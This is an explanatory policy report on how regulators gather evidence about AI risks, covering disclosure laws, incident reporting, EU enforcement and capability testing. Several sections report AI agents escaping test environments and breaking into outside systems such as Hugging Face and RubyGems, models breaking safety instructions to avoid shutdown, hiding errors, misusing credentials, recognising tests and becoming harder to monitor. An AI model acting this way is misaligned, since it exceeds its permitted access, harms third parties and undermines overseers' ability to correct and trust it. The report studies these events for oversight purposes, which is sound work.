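# How regulators learn about the social, economic, sovereignty and existential risks of AI

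## What regulators must judge, and why AI makes it hard

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, from drafting a letter to finding a security flaw in a bank's software, and other firms can build them into their products. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Governments have begun to write rules for these models and set up regulators to enforce them. These regulators must judge what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, but they usually know less about the models than the companies that sell them. To learn more, they use company documents, tests, incident records, statistics, forecasts and expert opinion, all of which can mislead.

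### One model, four officials

Suppose a foreign company launches a general-purpose model in a mid-sized country. It sells the model as a chat app and rents it to banks, hospitals and ministries, which build it into their own systems. Four officials take an interest.

The consumer regulator starts from complaints. The app tends to flatter its users and agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy, and some of those users are children or people in distress. The United Nations panel describes a 14-year-old boy whose mother testified to the US Congress that he had become absorbed in a fantasy with a chatbot. When he disclosed severe distress, the chatbot neither suggested professional help nor alerted anyone, and he later took his own life. The regulator is looking at social risk, which is possible harm to people's rights, safety, health, relationships or shared information.

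Labour ministry officials worry that firms will stop hiring junior staff. Economic risk is possible harm to employment, incomes, competition or financial stability, so the ministry shares responsibility for it with competition authorities and central banks.

The digital sovereignty office wants to know what happens if the supplier raises its prices, changes the model's safeguards or switches the service off. A state faces sovereignty risk when it could lose practical control over decisions or services because they depend on AI that others control. This risk remains even if the country's hospitals are very happy with the model.

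The national security adviser asks whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or help a criminal group take down a power grid. The adviser also asks whether it could act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or correct, known as "loss of control". Global catastrophic risk is the possibility of serious harm on a worldwide scale. Existential risk is its extreme end, the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it.

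A single event can concern the regulators of all four kinds of risk. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it believed the model could make large AI-powered cyberattacks more likely. The Decoder reported that it gave access to 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations. The security concern was well founded. Within weeks, testers running preview models of this kind had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many regard as one of the most secure in the world. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

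Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, saw an economic problem in the same decision. Large American banks already had the model, and Nagel wanted all relevant institutions to have it "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) expected European banks to get access within days or weeks, but Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that they were still waiting four weeks later. In Brussels the dispute was about sovereignty. A critic in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* argued that Europe has no strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed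 to see". If attackers used such a flaw to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm to patients would be social.

The four classes of risk overlap, so an official who adds them up as if they were separate will count the same software flaw several times.

### Regulators and policymakers

Only the first of the four officials certainly works for a regulator, a public body that applies and enforces rules. The others are policymakers, a wider group that includes anyone who makes or shapes public rules, such as legislators, ministers and senior officials. The roles overlap in practice, because a regulator that drafts guidance or advises a minister also shapes rules.

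Regulators and ministries need different facts. A regulator acts against a particular company over a particular product, and the company can challenge it in court, so national averages won't help the regulator much. A ministry deciding whether to pay for retraining can work with averages and forecasts, and has little use for one chatbot's test results.

### What a risk consists of

Specialists in floods and earthquakes have terms for the parts of a risk, and these apply quite well to AI. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people and property where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to harm from it. Likelihood is the chance of a given loss over a given period, and severity is the size of that loss.

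Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has seven to nine million speakers but few digital texts for a translation model to learn from. This shortage can cause errors when clinics use machine translation. The United Nations panel describes a real case in which software turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides.

Now some invented numbers. A group of clinics uses such a tool to translate 10,000 notes for patients a year, and one note in 200 comes out with a dangerous error. That makes 50 dangerous notes. If a nurse who reads Tigrinya checks every note and catches nine errors in ten, the number that reaches patients is

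10,000 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 5 a year.

The hazard is the mistranslation, the exposure is the 10,000 notes, and the vulnerability is the share of errors that nobody catches. Severity depends on what the patient does next, which could range from asking the nurse about an absurd note to stopping an antibiotic she needs.

Without the nurse, the figure rises from five to 50, even though the model is exactly the same. A laboratory test of the software would give the regulator only the one-in-200 figure. This is why *Disaster risk information* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations' disaster-risk office (UNDRR), requires information on hazards, exposure, vulnerability and capacity together (the nurse is capacity). The United Nations panel similarly concludes that an evaluation of AI should cover the deployed system with its tools, surroundings and users.

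Two risks can also have the same average harm but differ in how easily a regulator can measure them. Five injuries every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 5,000 injuries both average five injuries a year. A regulator with decent records can establish the first figure in a few years. Establishing the second would take many centuries of records, so the regulator has to estimate it from tests, models and judgement. PreventionWeb calls the risk of frequent, mild events extensive risk and the risk of rarer, severe events intensive risk. Most social risks from AI look like extensive risks, and global catastrophes look like intensive ones.

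### Information asymmetry

In the clinic example, the software company is best placed to know the error rate and the clinic knows about the nurse, but the regulator starts out knowing neither. Economists call such a difference in knowledge between two parties an information asymmetry. The one that worries AI officials most is between themselves and the companies.

Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but the United Nations panel writes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Companies also set the danger thresholds above which they restrict a model, and no outside body checks those thresholds against a common standard. Makers of drugs and aircraft face rigorous independent assessment. The panel concludes that without similar assessment for AI, assurance of safety largely depends on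 the goodwill of developers.

Selective sharing can mislead even if every published number is true, as when a company runs 20 tests and publishes only the 15 that went well.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, another expert review of the evidence, write that outsiders mostly don't know which data developers used to train a model, which safety problems came up along the way, or how the model did on internal evaluations. They grant that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold this information, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping a model secure, but withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders can't get the information by building a copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Leading companies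 also keep more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell, so an official who studies the public version may not be seeing a company's most capable system.

The Mythos affair shows how much regulators' knowledge depends on who gets access to a model. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was running its own tests on the model while European authorities had almost no view of it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, reportedly arranged for its chair, Andrew Bailey, to meet Anthropic and hear about the threats to banks. A briefing is better than nothing, but it left the people who oversee the banking system relying on the model's maker to describe the danger.

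Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, defended Anthropic's choice in The Parliament Magazine, suggesting that the company may have wanted only the best outside testers, with the smallest risk of leaks. The British institute had a track record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". This is a reasonable way to pick a tester, but it still lets the company choose its own examiner, and an office that never gets access will find it hard to build a track record. The EU's cybersecurity agency eventually got access after negotiations between Brussels and the company, and by 10 September it was testing a later version, Mythos 5, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews highlighted the delay in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

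Companies themselves lack some of the answers regulators need. Developers can't always predict what a new model will do or explain why it produced a given output, and Bengio and colleagues treat these gaps in the science as a separate problem from secrecy. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a company's own results may unintentionally make a model look better than it is. Companies also know little about how their models are used after release. They can't see what people do with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

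### The evidence dilemma

Even if a regulator can get all the information, including the test results, the usage data and the nurse's working hours, collecting and checking it takes time, and companies release new models in the meantime.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early, on limited evidence, may introduce measures that don't work or do harm, and these can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to serious damage in the meantime. The United Nations panel, writing five months later, puts more weight on the risk of acting too late, because the moment to intervene may have passed by the time officials have the evidence they need to decide well. The panel also calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

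The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend holds and a law takes two years to draft and pass, the systems on the market when it takes effect will handle tasks between 11 and 64 times as long as systems could handle when drafting began. Expert reviews also fall behind, though by less. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and reported in February 2026, before Mythos arrived in April.

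Regulators have already made both kinds of mistake, or come close. Some governments decided which models should face extra duties by the computing power used to train them, which was a sensible proxy at the time. Developers then learned to improve models by using more computing power to answer each question, which a training threshold does not count. Chatbots may be an example of waiting too long. At least 24% of American adults use them for therapy or companionship, and the United Nations panel judges that this use has far outpaced both the safety evidence and the regulation.

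Neither group of scientists tells governments which mistake to prefer, and both avoid recommending particular policies. But when António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, launched the panel's work, his message to governments was "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This is a political judgement about which error is worse, and it is defensible where harm can't be undone. Officials can't infer from it how much evidence a particular measure needs, which surely differs between a warning label and a ban.

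### Records for some harms, forecasts for others

How badly the dilemma bites depends on the class of risk, because the evidence for some of them is much thicker than for others.

Social harms leave records such as complaints, court filings and entries in incident databases. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain such databases. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. This count proves that the harm exists, but it is a poor guide to how common the harm is because it covers only what somebody found and reported. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and how severe harms are remain limited for most AI harms.

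Regulators have better statistics on economic risk, but the causes are less clear. In the studies the United Nations panel cites, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may well be right, but the results may also differ because the studies used different data and methods. For the years ahead, the labour ministry has only forecasts, which the panel finds differ by a factor of about ten.

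The sovereignty office can measure dependence. In 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosted another 15%. In disaster-risk terms, these figures measure exposure. The harm itself would occur if a supplier or its government cut off a service during a dispute. The office has much less evidence about that, so it also has to work through scenarios. Europe's wait for Mythos is one real case, but a mild one, because no European hospital yet relied on the model.

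Regulators have no record of AI causing a global catastrophe to learn from, and they could never have one of it causing extinction. Their advisers rely on laboratory tests, models, forecasts and theoretical argument. In some experiments, AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which shows that such behaviour is possible. Turning that finding into a probability requires assumptions about how companies will deploy the systems, what powers the systems will have and who will monitor them. The United Nations panel acknowledges a similar problem with biological attacks, saying that studies indicate AI is lowering the expertise required but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

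The kind of evidence available about a risk can change. For years, evidence about AI-enabled cyberattacks came mainly from tests and forecasts. Bengio and colleagues now count cybersecurity among the areas with robust empirical evidence, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose models in their operations.

### From raw information to a decision

Information about any class of risk passes through several people before anyone acts on it. It may start as a company's safety document, a test result, a complaint, a payroll file, a list of data centres or a forecaster's guess. Analysts turn that into a measurement, then combine it with what they know about exposure and vulnerability to estimate the risk. Expert panels weigh the estimate against others. Someone then summarises it for a briefing or builds an exercise around it. Finally, a regulator or minister compares it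 with quite different risks and decides whether to ask for more information, issue a warning, restrict the product or leave it alone.

In the clinics, a mistranslated note is counted in an error rate, the error rate is used to estimate that there are five dangerous notes a year, and someone then has to decide whether five is too many. Each step makes the information easier to use but drops some of the doubt. The person deciding sees the estimate but seldom sees that it depends on a guess about the nurse.

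## Getting information from AI companies

In the clinic example, the software company knew its error rate but the regulator didn't. Governments can narrow that gap by requiring companies to hand over what they know, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws to do this for the most powerful models. A regulator can read what a company publishes, receive a notice when something goes wrong, send formal questions or examine the model itself. It may also hear from an employee, or from a company that volunteers information in confidence. Most of these channels depend on the company first deciding that it has something to report, and they tend to fail at that step.

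### What companies publish

Leading developers publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangers the company will test for, what results would be too dangerous and how the company will respond to them. A model report, often called a system card, accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. Companies began writing both voluntarily, so for years they could drop a promise without breaking any law.

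California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside testers' involvement. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

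State law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the companies still write the frameworks, so a company can probably avoid being caught in a violation by promising to "take appropriate steps" rather than to stop at a precise test score.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This covers models that the public never sees, which matters because leading companies keep more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell, as the first section described.

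In the EU, the fullest documents go to the regulator. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, though many free, open-source models are exempt. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

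These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that turns them into steps, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories give their framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and submit a model report by the time they put the model on the market. They need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to manage the risk. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, and companies that don't sign must show this in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes OpenAI's account of how its practices match the Code.

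### Incident notices

Frameworks describe what a company intends to do, so regulators rely on compulsory incident notices to learn what went wrong. These notices are new in AI. In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law more closely.

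| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million |
| To whom | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
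| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that size might well choose to pay California's fine rather than publish something embarrassing, although a public lawsuit would hurt it more than the fine.

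Signatories to the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies a little less afraid to report.

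But a short deadline doesn't help if the company decides that an event isn't a serious incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A near miss, in which a model does something alarming but harms nobody, seems to fall outside the definition.

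California's list is narrower in some respects. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. If an AI system broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, the incident could arguably fall outside the list.

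### From a question to a fine

If a company's documents and notices aren't enough, the Commission can ask for more information. It has held enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission usually begins with a request for information. Companies must answer, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if one doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The threat of a fine distinguishes a formal request from an informal one, but it deters wrong answers only if the Commission can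 detect them.

The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to the source code, the model's trained parameters and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which stops the company from learning the test questions. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

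SB 53 gives California officials no comparable right to examine a model. They receive the developer's written disclosures and need some other way to find out if these are false.

An evaluation can lead to corrective measures. Under the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A fine takes longer because the Commission first opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The company can see the documents behind the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may read the full versions of those that contain another firm's secrets.

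The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on first-sight evidence of a breach. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The EU thus addresses the evidence dilemma from the first section by letting officials act temporarily on weak evidence and gather stronger evidence afterwards.

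These powers cover the model, but someone also has to monitor the product that people use, where many of the social risks arise. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. The researcher Lena-Maria Böswald recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments, because neither law can replace the other (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Otherwise the team that knows how a model was built may never learn what the other team knows about its effects on teenagers.

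### The 2026 incidents

The AI Office's first serious case came before its powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, so the incident notice worked in this case.

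On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, many because they had published little or nothing about their training data.

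Then the AI Office learned of an incident that OpenAI had not formally reported. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reported that the registry had suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site but described their tasks as harmless. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

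A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no official incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. OpenAI had therefore formally reported only the most serious of these three incidents involving outside systems. Euractiv suggests that the company interprets the reporting duty narrowly. That may be legal because the definition is so vague, but it means the regulator learns about the smaller cases from people outside the company.

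*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Small incidents matter to regulators because they can reveal a pattern before a large one happens. The RubyGems incident, for example, came two months before the Hugging Face one.

Companies did tell the public more that month. OpenAI announced a framework for faster reporting and disclosed six more cases of models misbehaving in training or testing, such as by hiding errors and misusing credentials (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test.

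By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Follow-up questions came in the autumn, some from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists them: every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

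The question about "every instance" is probably the most useful, because the answer can't lawfully leave out events that the company itself judged to be below the reporting threshold.

In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five months after the Hugging Face disclosure, the Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Staffing may partly explain the slow pace, since the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times figure that Uuk reports. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

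### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The companies may have a legal defence, because these incidents happened during tests and the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition doesn't clearly cover an agent that got out of a simulation it was supposed to stay inside.

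The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

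Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and thinks using these powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them.

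If the company later sells the model, the Commission can argue that the company owed a risk assessment covering the whole period of development, including the tests. That argument is much weaker if the model never leaves the company. A developer could therefore face fewer questions about a dangerous model it keeps for itself than about one it sells, although both can break into a hospital's computers. The courts haven't ruled on this, and legislators could settle it faster by amending the Act.

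Even after a favourable ruling, regulators would still need an effective remedy, because an order to withdraw a model does little if the model was never placed on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a company can reply that it has shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested checking whether signatories keep the Code's commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards. Pandit also suggested making clear that regulators could require limits on internet access until a problem is fixed.

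### Employees who speak up

If a company doesn't report something, its employees may be the only people who know about it. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees who face retaliation can sue. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

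The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act's own rules. Workers can report to the AI Office through a dedicated tool. Mätzler notes that the office has also set up a complaint tool and a channel for downstream providers, the firms that build products on someone else's model. All of this reporting is voluntary, but employers have a legal duty not to retaliate.

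A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell protected disclosure from an ordinary breach of company rules. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

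The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

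Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But California's SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so an employee who takes a concern to one may have less protection than if they took it to the attorney general. The omission is odd because the law also requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. If employees can't tell what they may say to an evaluator, they will probably say less, and the evaluation will look more favorable than it should.

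### Telling a government in confidence

Some information would do harm if a company published it. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) disclosed that the two companies had told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

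A newly found weakness is hard to fit into any of the three incident laws, because nothing has gone wrong yet. So the companies could choose whom to tell, when and in how much detail, and those laws set no obvious penalty for telling nobody.

There is a good case for keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret at first, because attackers can use the published details and replacing the cryptography in millions of devices takes years. Security researchers routinely tell the maker of a faulty product first and publish once there is a fix. Confidentiality also helps regulators get more ordinary information. Companies will tell a regulator more if they trust it not to pass their secrets to competitors, which is one reason the EU's procedures protect business secrets so carefully.

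Banks and hospitals outside the United States use much the same cryptography as those inside it. If the companies tell only one government about a weakness, that government can protect its own systems first. It can also, in principle, use the weakness to read other countries' messages, which intelligence agencies have an obvious interest in doing. For the official in the digital sovereignty office, this is a more serious version of Europe's wait for Mythos, because Europeans at least knew that Mythos existed. A government that nobody has told about a weakness doesn't know what to ask for.

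Telling every government would be reckless, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A small group of national cybersecurity agencies could agree in advance to receive such notices together, with a deadline for warning everyone else. The United States would have to give up an advantage, so companies would probably have to insist on this arrangement.

### Checking what companies declare

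Nearly everything so far depends on companies telling the truth about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declaration. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. They also urge the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market.

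Some checks would be fairly cheap. An official could compare a company's declared computing power with records from the data centre where it trained the model. Evaluators could repeat a random sample of the company's own tests. They wouldn't need to repeat them all, because the company wouldn't know in advance which ones they would pick. If a company had misstated five of its 50 results and evaluators chose ten at random, they would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five.

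Sampling can't find an incident that the company left out entirely, so regulators also need records from somebody else. Months before the public learned of OpenAI's part in the attack on RubyGems, the organisation that runs RubyGems knew the date of the attack and how many malicious files it had removed. If organisations that suffer such attacks also reported them to the AI Office, its staff could compare those reports with the AI companies' own and ask about anything missing.

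## Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

Regulators can learn what a model has already done from incident reports, but finding out what it could do before anyone gets hurt requires testing. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, including any dangerous abilities. It can show quite convincingly that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one, because a low score can also come from a faulty test, a small budget or a model that recognised the test.

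Some tests measure whether a model is able to do something dangerous, and others measure whether it tends to. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety evaluation" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Regulators need both kinds of test, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have dangerous abilities that people could use if its refusals failed.

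### From a threat to a decision

The national security adviser in the first section feared that a criminal group could use a new model to take down a power grid. To test for this threat, evaluators first set out who the attackers are, what they can do without AI and where they usually get stuck. Skilled hackers may only want the model to save them time, but beginners would need it to do nearly everything, so evaluators would test the model differently for each group.

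Evaluators can't rehearse an attack on a working power grid, so they choose tasks that stand in for it. Some are short puzzles that test a single skill, such as finding a hidden piece of text on a protected computer. For longer attacks, they build a cyber range, an imitation of an organisation's network. Early in 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two of its ranges. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. A range never fully matches a real network. One with no security staff watching for intruders, for example, is easier to attack than the network of a well-run company.

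The evaluators then try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a step called elicitation. They give it suitable tools, try different instructions and allow it plenty of computing time. If the developer agrees, they use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. If the evaluators make only a half-hearted attempt, the model will get a low score even though a determined criminal could get more out of it.

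Evaluators then score the model by its pass rate. If it completes the attack in two runs out of ten, its pass rate is 20%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 56% at 95% confidence. Evaluators can learn more from the same ten runs by counting how many stages the model finished each time and reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what it did. AISI notes that a software bug can stop a model from solving a task, in which case the pass rate understates the model's ability.

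Evaluators compare the score with a threshold, the level of ability that should trigger an action such as delaying the release, strengthening safeguards or limiting access to vetted customers. They should set the threshold before the test, since people who want to release a model can easily explain away a score they have already seen. An outsider can check a specific threshold, such as "at least one complete attack in ten runs", but not a vague one, such as "significant assistance to attackers".

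The United States adopted a threshold of this kind for hacking in June 2026, when the president signed an executive order on frontier AI. Under the order, security agencies build classified tests, and a model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they first release it to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August, weeks after the agents' break-ins described in the previous section, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

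The framework is voluntary, and if a model crosses the threshold, the government gets early access to it rather than banning it. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the work. That seems a modest request, given that the test's questions, pass mark and results are all secret.

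### What government testers do

AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, is the best known of the government testing bodies. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers subjects including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

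Neither body is a regulator, so someone else has to decide what to do about a worrying result. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

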